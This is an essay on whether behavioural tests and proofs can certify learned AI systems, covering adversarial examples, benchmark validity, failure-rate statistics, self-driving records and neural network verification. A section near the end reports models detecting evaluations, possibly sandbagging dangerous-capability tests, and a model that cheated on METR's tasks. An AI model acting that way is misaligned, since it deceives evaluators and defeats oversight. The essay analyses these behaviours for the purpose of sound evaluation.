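Passing the bar exam is good evidence that a person can practise law. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2026 that it is weaker evidence that an AI can. He reasons that no exam can test everything, so we have to make educated guesses about the rest. We are good at these guesses when the candidate is a person. *Lovecraftian intelligence*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, says that we understand other people by assuming they think as we do and treating the differences as small. An examiner who reads a good analysis of a contract assumes the candidate knows that the cases she cites must be real.

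Krueger thinks we aren't entitled to make such guesses about an AI, because it may use concepts unlike ours. His main evidence is adversarial inputs, which look unremarkable to a person but make a system fail, even when it otherwise seems to have grasped the concept well. People generally can't predict how the system will misbehave on these inputs.

Krueger also argues that training makes the outward signs of trustworthiness less informative. Human trust relies on cues that are hard to fake, such as the nervousness most people show when they lie, and there is no reason to expect the same cues from an AI. Developers train AI systems to imitate human language and to win human approval. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. Krueger grants that AI systems have an advantage over humans, because people can look at the computations behind an AI's output,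 even if they struggle to understand them. He regards this as the main reason to trust an AI.

Ying and colleagues call a system human-level if it matches people's accuracy, and human-like if it also has similar patterns of error and uncertainty. The bar exam measures only whether a system is human-level, but the examiner's guesses about everything the exam left out depend on the system being human-like. So Krueger is right that the same score supports fewer conclusions about a machine than about a person. How many fewer depends on how often machines that pass go on to fail elsewhere, which only experiments can determine.

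### Networks that are right for other reasons

The sceptic's third premise is that a learned system can show the features a standard checks while reaching its outputs on other grounds. The most direct evidence comes from adversarial examples, which looked like malfunctions until 2019, when Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle and altered each one, too slightly for a person to see, until a trained network classified it as another kind chosen at random. Then they changed the label to match the network's answer, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat".

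The labels in this new collection made no sense to a person. Ilyas and colleagues trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It could have learned this only from the invisible alterations, so the same patterns must occur in real photographs of cats. The original network had been using real evidence that people can't perceive. This is a clear example of premise 3, because the network was often right for reasons that no examiner would have thought of.

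That experiment used image classifiers from 2019. In a review of the evidence, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, revised August 2026) still reports that small corruptions of an image cause sharp drops in performance. But the studies it cites for this date from 2015 to 2020, so they are better evidence about that generation of networks than about the newest ones.

Networks can also fail without invisible patterns, through shortcut learning, in which a network picks up something incidental that happens to go with the right answer in its data, like the stripes of the zebra crossing. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts Over Signal* (DeGrave and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical case. Many researchers training networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had taken the images of infected patients from one set of hospitals and the rest from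 another. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues traced part of the difference to marks outside the lungs, such as the letters that radiographers place on an image to show left and right. These letters looked different from hospital to hospital, so a network could use them to predict the diagnosis from where the image was taken.

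These networks are small and old by the standards of 2026, but the letters would help a larger network in the same way, because they do predict the disease in that data. The case also counts against the sceptic in one way. Premise 3 was true of these networks, but a well-chosen test, on another hospital's images, still exposed the problem without anyone having to read their weights.

D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 why an ordinary test may miss this kind of difference. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently in use. In one experiment, they trained the same image network 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers it started from. The 50 networks scored nearly the same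 on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied much more when the researchers degraded the photographs, for example by changing the contrast.

A network that copes with poor contrast is about as likely to pass the ordinary test as one that doesn't, so a pass gives almost no evidence of which kind it is. The result is also awkward for learning assurance, which puts much of its scrutiny on the data and the training process, because all 50 networks had the same data and process. A certifier who approves one of them learns rather little about how the manufacturer's next trained version will behave, unless she tests that version too. Developers can afford to train a small image network 50 times, but hardly the largest language models, so developers of those usually can't find out how much their product's behavior depends on chance.

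### What benchmark scores measure

For language models, the nearest thing to a standard exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of them. Only 53.4% of the papers that introduced these benchmarks offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Nearly half of the papers' definitions of what they meant to measure were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example.

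In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank the models in much the same order, and benchmarks for different qualities should agree less. But benchmarks for the same safety quality often agreed only weakly, and benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed about as well as benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, two benchmarks agreed more when they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they shared a subject.

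The paper notes that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because researchers have different and equally reasonable ideas of bias or refusal. That explains less well another of its findings, that the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is also often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A certificate of low bias based on that score might really certify good reasoning, which is the same kind of failure as in the coffee pot standard.

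Freiesleben and Zezulka are more hopeful, provided that people say which conclusion they want to draw and what it assumes. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that dominated research on image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt it by the same method with new photographs, networks scored about 11% to 14% worse. But the networks' ranking hardly changed, and the drop was smaller for newer and more accurate ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which network is better but poor evidence about how often a network will be wrong elsewhere.

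That is fine for researchers who want to know whether the field is making progress, but less useful to a certifier, because a certificate usually states a threshold. A network that barely cleared 90% on the original photographs would probably have failed on the new ones, even if it was still the best network on the market.

### How much the objections weaken the premises

One objection is that adversarial errors may come from how networks process their inputs, and may not be evidence about their concepts. People fall for optical illusions without having strange ideas about lines. When a reader put a version of this to Krueger, he called it a good point and said he knew of no research on the question in that form. The reader added that differences in sensory processing might be fixable, whereas a machine whose concepts differ from ours could be a more lasting problem.

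If the objection is right, it removes much of the evidence for alien concepts, which Krueger's argument needs. It weakens premise 3 much less, because that premise is only that the grounds are different. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found do predict cats, whether we call them concepts or textures, and the hospital's letters were visible. The danger to a man in the road is also much the same whether the car misperceives him or has the wrong concept of him. The practical benefit would be in fixing such failures, since engineers can already prove for some networks that no sufficiently small change to an input will alter the answer.

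Another objection applies mainly to language models. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may pick up human concepts along with the words. Queloz and Beckmann report that Ilya Sutskever, a leading figure in the development of these models, thinks predicting text well requires understanding the reality behind it. To predict the end of a detective story, for example, a model has to keep track of the facts, lies and motives. Much of the bad behaviour that people offer as proof of alien minds, such as antisemitism in a chatbot, also looks rather human.

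This weakens premise 3 for language models, I think considerably. GPT-5's results on the reworded exam are what one would expect from a system that shares most of the relevant concepts with the people who wrote it. But a keystone fails if even one mistaken interpretation passes it, and a system that shares most of those concepts may still misinterpret others. The models that could define a concept but not use it had also learned from human text. Definitions are probably among the easiest things to learn from text, since textbooks are full of them. The objection therefore supports trusting a pass for everyday uses more than for functions where one failure in a million is too many. It gives almost no reason to trust a pass by the pedestrian network, which was trained only on labeled photographs.

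The most damaging objection to premise 2 is that it describes only the standards we have, which were made for people, and we could write others for machines. Bean and colleagues note that an exam for people is unlikely to repeat a question in several phrasings, because that would waste time, but that doing so is sensible with a language model. A standard for medical networks could require testing on images from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data, and one for cars could require testing on photographs of people far from any crossing. People can understand all of these requirements, and they check for faults that machines are known to have.

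So premise 2 is true of many existing tests, but it need not be true of every written standard. The remaining difficulty is practical. An examiner can write a short exam for people because she knows what mistakes they make, and she would need to know what mistakes machines make to write a short exam for them. Mancoridis and colleagues found that a longer keystone helped only a little. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks from the same training process can have different weaknesses, so a list of one version's faults may not fit the next.

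A certifier could also estimate a system's accuracy from a random sample of questions, rather than try to infer understanding from a few clever ones. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model which gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions of the same kind, even if it has potemkins. This conclusion doesn't rely on an analogy with people, but it does require the certifier to draw her sample from the conditions in which people will use the system, and to claim nothing about other conditions.

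## What behavioural testing can and cannot show

Behavioural testing uses only a sample of a system's inputs and outputs, so a certifier can test a neural network, just like a thermostat, without knowing how it reaches its answers. But testing can't show whether a system meets some kinds of requirement, and for others it would take too long to be practical.

### Requirements that tests can refute or verify

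In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) treat a system as the set of behaviours it can show, where a behaviour might be an input paired with an output. A test reveals some of these behaviours but can't rule out others.

A requirement can be a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition, such as "never brake on an empty road", rules behaviours out, so removing behaviours from a car can't make the car violate it. An obligation, such as "be able to stop without the driver's help", requires some behaviour to be present, so adding behaviours can't make the car violate it.

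Let R be the set of systems that meet a requirement, and let C(t) be the set of systems that could have produced an observation t. The observation refutes the requirement if C(t) and R share no members, and verifies it if all of C(t) lies inside R. A hypothetical chaotic system that can do anything could have produced any observation, so it belongs to every C(t). It can do whatever an obligation demands, so it meets every obligation that any system can meet, and tests can never refute such an obligation. Tests also can never verify a prohibition that rules anything out, because the chaotic system breaks it.

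A single test can show that a system has broken a prohibition or met an obligation. For example, a car that brakes once on an empty road has broken a prohibition on doing so, and a car that stops once by itself has met an obligation to be able to. Testing can therefore show the absence of one kind of bug, a missing ability, despite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His remark does hold for forbidden behaviour, and for a stronger reason than the one he usually gave. He pointed to the enormous number of possible inputs, but Torabi Dashti and Basin show that even infinitely many tests couldn't rule out forbidden behaviour, because a system may respond differently the next time it gets the same input.

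This is a problem for certifiers, because most of what people want from a safety certificate is a prohibition. Some requirements are even harder to test, because testing can neither refute nor verify them. Suppose a bank's letters must not reveal who applied for a loan, so the system must never send an applicant a letter that it wouldn't also send to at least one other. A tester can't verify this. If she finds a letter that went to only one of the applicants she tested, she hasn't refuted it either, because someone she didn't test might get the same letter.

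Small differences in a standard's wording can also affect what testing can show. If the standard requires the car to brake eventually, no test of finite length can show that the car fails to meet it, because the car might still brake after the test ends. If the standard requires the car to brake within half a second, a single slower response shows that the car fails to meet it.

In practice, testers make assumptions that let them draw much stronger conclusions than this theory permits. One cup of hot water shows that a coffee machine is broken if we assume that the machine is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Nobody assumes this of a slot machine, and no run of losing spins can show that it never pays out. But determinism is a prohibition on giving two different outputs for the same input, so tests can't verify it. An engineer may be able to establish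 it by reading the code, as she could for the pedestrian network if it runs the same fixed arithmetic every time. Developers usually make language models choose their words partly at random, however.

Testing a network on a set of photographs shows only how it handles those photographs, even if the network is deterministic. To generalise further, testers assume that a system handles similar inputs in the same way, which Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) call the uniformity hypothesis in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. For example, engineers might divide a car's speeds into ranges and assume that brakes that work at 35 km/h also work at 72 km/h because both speeds are in the range from 30 to 80 km/h. But a trained network can give different answers for two photographs that match on every feature the testers listed. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore assign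 probabilities to the conditions in the operating domain and aim to state how often the network is right.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

Torabi Dashti and Basin leave such statistical guarantees out of their theory. A certificate that promises only that failures are rare can use them.

Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n trials without a failure is then:

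(1 − p)ⁿ

The certifier wants to know how large p could be without making a clean record very surprising. She sets this chance equal to 5% and takes logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

The 95% means that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It is not the probability that the system is good. In the terms of the first section, the test keeps P(pass | unacceptable) at or below 5% without anyone looking inside the system.

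If the pedestrian network may fail at most once in a million demands, the certifier needs 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if there is one failure. Someone has to establish the right answer for every photograph, but a large company could do it. The developer also takes a risk, because a network that fails exactly once in a million demands meets the requirement but has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, the network would need a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the standard allows.

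Now suppose the requirement is at most one failure in a billion hours, as it is for the aircraft functions whose failure would be most dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, the certifier needs 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether engineers could get round this by running many copies at once. They used a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and a test that ends after three failures. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the test would still take 342 years on average. Speeding up the tests helps more, but only for systems that rarely handle inputs. They calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, waiting for just one failure would take over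 a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, and about 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. Flight controls and self-driving cars handle many inputs a second.

The rule also depends heavily on the trials being independent, and consecutive frames of video are not. If the network misses a man in one frame, it will probably miss him in the next. Three million frames, which at 30 frames a second is only 28 hours of driving, therefore amount to fewer than 3 million independent trials.

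Salako and Zhao use a model in which the system fails on a fraction x of demands, and a failure follows another failure with probability λ. If x is small, the bound becomes roughly:

x ≈ 3 / ((1 − λ) × n)

If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the certifier needs 30 million clean trials instead of 3 million. In the extreme case where λ is 1, every trial has the same result as the first. A system with a 50% probability of failure on each demand would then have an even chance of a perfect record, however long the test. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. They recommend that assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

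### What other evidence can add

Testing doesn't have to supply all the evidence if the certifier has other reasons to trust the system. Suppose a network either never fails or fails once in a million demands. Given her confidence before testing, Bayes' theorem gives the number of failure-free trials she needs to be 95% sure that it never fails.

| Her confidence before testing | Clean trials needed |
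|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

So good evidence from other sources can cut the testing needed by half or more. The danger, shown in the bottom row, is that a certifier who is confident enough at the start can issue the certificate without testing anything.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked where confidence in software could come from when the reliability requirement is very strict. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but she can test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, she essentially has to believe it before the test.

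The developer's record is one possible source of evidence. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous products, and the certifier knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next product is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is about 92%, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new product isn't good enough, with no limit on how bad it could be. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. There is even less reason to assume this for networks, since 50 networks trained on the same data with the same procedure had different weaknesses.

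Another idea is to have several moderately reliable systems vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Three pedestrian networks trained on similar photographs might well all learn to look for the stripes.

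A certifier can't easily use testing to find out whether two versions fail independently, either. Suppose they fail together once in 10 million hours. In a hundred years of testing, she would most likely never see a joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that they were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining a good development record with a long clean test is better than having either alone, but they don't think it is dramatically better. Their argument is about ordinary software, whose designers understand what they have written. For a learned system, the certifier has lost much of that source of confidence and must rely more on the tests.

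### Certificates that state a tolerated failure rate

None of this rules out a certificate for a less demanding failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes one based on sampling the system's behaviour and checking it against a regulator's limits. The paper compares the tolerated failure rate to a speed limit, which also reflects a judgment about how many accidents people will accept in return for getting around. Because the regulator's limits are public, another tester could repeat the procedure and overturn the certificate, which is an advantage over documents that contain no checkable claim about behaviour.

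The paper's main example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The tester takes photographs that the network classifies correctly and disturbs each one many times, for instance by adding glare or scratches on the lens. Each time, she records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, she can use the curve to calculate how often a disturbance would make the network misclassify the photograph. She averages the results over many photographs and uses a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error.

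This procedure has a serious gap because it starts from photographs that the network already gets right. The network that looks for stripes misses a man in the middle of the block even in a perfect photograph. The calculation would exclude that photograph, so the certificate would cover the network's resistance to glare and scratches but not its failure to detect the man.

The paper also sets the tolerated failure rate in this example at one in a billion per hour, which the method can't plausibly reach. Hoeffding's inequality requires this many photographs for a margin of error t and a 1% risk of being wrong:

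n = ln(100) / (2t²)

A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 photographs, which is practical. A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years at a million photographs a second.

The bell curve doesn't solve this, because it lets the tester estimate the chance of events far rarer than any she has seen only if the scores keep following the curve where she has no data. In one check on a language model, the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That is impressive for a figure near 94%, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a probability of one in a billion.

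*Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges several of these limits. It calls the braking example a proof of concept and gives no measured results for it. It says that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic pocket of failures, and that a regulator could choose a range of disturbances that leaves out the real dangers. Such a certificate looks most useful where people can tolerate about one failure in a thousand and the tester can sample from actual use.

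### Self-driving cars as the best case

Self-driving cars come closest to meeting these conditions at a large scale. Their failures are easy to recognise, their makers can count the miles, and human drivers provide a standard anyone can understand. Testers can compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers without interpreting the network.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much driving this would take. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

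A clean record of this length wouldn't show how much safer the cars were. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, a researcher would need to observe roughly 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

Kalra and Paddock were thinking of test fleets. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since built up a record by carrying passengers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a study in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They compared the crashes Waymo has to report to federal regulators with crashes by human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for injuries missing from police reports. Waymo's cars had about 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths.

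This is strong evidence that would be hard to explain away with minor objections to the method. Someone who accepted the sceptic's argument would not expect it, since nobody obtained it by understanding how the cars' networks recognise a pedestrian. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet needs far fewer miles to show an improvement in injuries than in deaths.

The record was still too short to compare deaths. Human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths would hardly have differed from the human record. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the 3/n rule would have put the upper limit at 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average. A lower injury rate makes a lower death rate likely, but that inference depends on how crashes work, and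 the count alone can't establish it.

The comparison is also limited because the company employs the researchers. It chooses where and when its cars operate too, so the results may not apply in a snowstorm or an unfamiliar city. And the record exists only because regulators had already let the cars onto public roads. A certifier who has to decide before anyone uses a system can't wait for 56.7 million miles of driving, and can at most approve a small fleet, watch it and let it grow.

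### Tests that differ from real use

Waymo's miles come from real use, which most tests of learned systems do not sample. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability depends on where people run it, so the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred crosses away from the stripes, and the test photographs include none of them. The network that looks for stripes could pass 3 million trials without a failure. The certifier would put the network's failure rate below one in a million, but on the road it would miss one pedestrian in a hundred. Testing on more photographs of the same kind would make her more confident in her estimate without correcting it.

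Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore require test cases to cover the whole operating domain, to match how often each condition occurs, and to be numerous enough to support statistical conclusions. They also want the tests to be independent of the developers, whose test photographs tend to share the gaps in the training data. Meeting these requirements is difficult but imaginable for street scenes, whereas nobody can list the conditions in which a general-purpose language model will be used, let alone say how often each one occurs.

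Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a system built around it and then to several systems working together.

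### Systems that change after the test

The failure rate in the 3/n rule belongs to one fixed system. If the developer changes it, strictly speaking the count starts again.

This is a problem even when the change is a repair. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054 units. Nearly twelve times as much running time had improved reliability less than fourfold. The faults that show up often are found and fixed first, and each remaining fault takes longer to find. A bad repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the program for a long time again.

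An engineer who repairs ordinary code can see which lines she changed and work out what they affect. Retraining a network can shift all its weights a little, so she has less reason to think that the old record still applies. *Bounding the Black Box* would require a new certificate after every material update. Waymo also updates its software, so a succession of related systems drove its millions of miles, and judging whether the newest is as safe as its predecessors partly means judging the company.

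### Models that notice the test

A photograph doesn't indicate to the pedestrian network whether it is being tested, but a language model's prompts may contain many clues, such as an artificial scenario or a question in the style of a well-known benchmark. A model's ability to distinguish testing from use is called evaluation awareness.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. In about 83% of random pairings of a test transcript with a real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group managed 92%. Because the researchers asked the models directly,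 this is evidence that models can tell the difference, but not that they usually think about it or act on it.

These models are old by now, and the concern has grown. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote publicly that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more testing doesn't help. Three million clean trials would limit its failure rate under observation to one in a million, but would not limit its failure rate in use. For such a model, P(pass | unacceptable) and the likelihood ratio of a pass would both be close to 1. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of a dangerous ability, so that its developers underestimate what it can do.

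It is uncertain how much this undermines present tests, because a model can notice a test without behaving differently in it. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models, when they cheat on a task, are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce said that test results are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Both may be right, but a certificate based on such tests also depends on the claim that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that claim needs other evidence.

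### Who decides what counts as a pass

Even with a good sample and a model that behaves naturally, someone has to decide which behaviours are failures. A car crash is easy to classify, but a long task on a computer may not be, since a model can sometimes get the required result by exploiting a flaw in how the testers score it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, so the time horizon METR reported in June 2026 was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

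Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Either can be reasonable, because someone who wants to hire the model for honest work should treat cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could achieve by any means might not. Neither the model's behaviour nor repeating the tests would settle which rule to use. A standard that required closer supervision for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would exempt this model under one of the three scoring rules and apply to it under the other two.

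## Mathematical proofs about networks that nobody can read

A mathematical proof about a network can cover every input in a region, including infinitely many that no test will ever try. Engineers can already produce such proofs for some networks without knowing what any unit in them represents. This is a serious problem for the sceptical argument, because being unable to read a network matters much less if a certifier can rule out its failures without reading it.

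### Proof as a search that finds nothing

Formal verification starts with a region of inputs and a property that the network's outputs should have there. A program called a verifier searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it rules out every part of the region, the property holds for every input in the region.

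A very small network shows how this works. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it has two units:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)

The output is a + b. Units like these, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, are called ReLUs (rectified linear units) and are very common. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Neither unit can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed 2, but that bound is too loose to prove the limit. The verifier therefore splits the region in two. If x is positive, b is zero and the output is x. If x is negative, a is zero and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so it never exceeds 1.5.

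Verification did not require anyone to say what the network was for. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once the verifier has fixed which, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, which standard methods handle exactly. The difficulty is the number of cases, up to 2³⁰⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs.

### The collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks of this size that were built for a practical use. The networks were for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice originally came from a 2-gigabyte table, and its developers trained 45 networks to replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the 3/n rule would only have given an upper bound of about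 two in a million on the failure rate, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft in feet (ρ), the direction in which it lies (θ) and its heading relative to one's own (ψ), both in radians, and the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second (v_own and v_int). The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

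One property reads, in words: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming towards us, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, the region is:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

To find a violation, the solver adds the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four, and looks for an input that satisfies all the conditions.

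The solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, at first allows them to be mismatched, and then fixes the mismatches one at a time. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often shows that a ReLU is always on or always off in the region. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

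They checked this property on 42 networks and proved it for every one. It took just under eight hours in total and 52,080 splits, a vanishingly small fraction of the possible cases. Other properties gave more mixed results:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
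| Same conditions: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Large vertical separation: the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after advice to turn weakly left: the network repeats that advice or gives the all-clear | 1 | False |

In the last case, simulations had revealed that the network disagreed with the original table. The counterexample confirmed this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A failed proof attempt can therefore be useful, since it gives the engineers an exact input to investigate.

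### How far verification scales

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because one only has to run the network, but nobody knows a method that always finds one or rules one out without the time exploding as networks grow. Their proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "A or B or C" becomes:

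y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

A clause has the value 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up the values of n clauses can output n only if the puzzle has a solution that makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

That result concerns the worst case, and verification has improved greatly in practice since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's latest annual contest, which ran 13 verifiers on computers of similar cost. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In the original work, the verifier took days on some of those problems and never finished others. The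 winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, mostly by computing bounds and splitting where they are too loose, as in the small example.

The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. Its size is a poor guide to how much anyone has proved about it, because the contest's problems for such networks concern small changes to particular photographs. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. Designers deliberately shrank the contest's image transformers to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The largest language models are more than a million times bigger than these.

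Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but this makes the network less accurate. The contest included networks trained in this way on small photographs of animals and vehicles. When the proofs had to cover changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every colour value, one network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove for 66.0% that no such change would alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35.5%. Even with this training, the verifier reached no verdict within the 1,000 seconds allowed for 14% of the photographs on a wider network.

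A certifier who relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Two researchers produced the runner-up in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code. Many verifiers also model networks as if they computed with exact numbers, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary may break the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, requiring verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate, simpler program could check them.

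### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for much larger networks and treats them as black boxes. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) counts a version that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2019 among the best-performing. To classify a photograph, the system now makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and gives the most common answer.

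The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every photograph within this distance of the original:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes about 2.33.

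The formula works because a small change to the photograph barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old cloud and the new one largely overlap, so the network's answers on them can't differ very much. At worst, moving the photograph by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. The runner-up catches up when

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ

and solving for r gives R.

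Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then:

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

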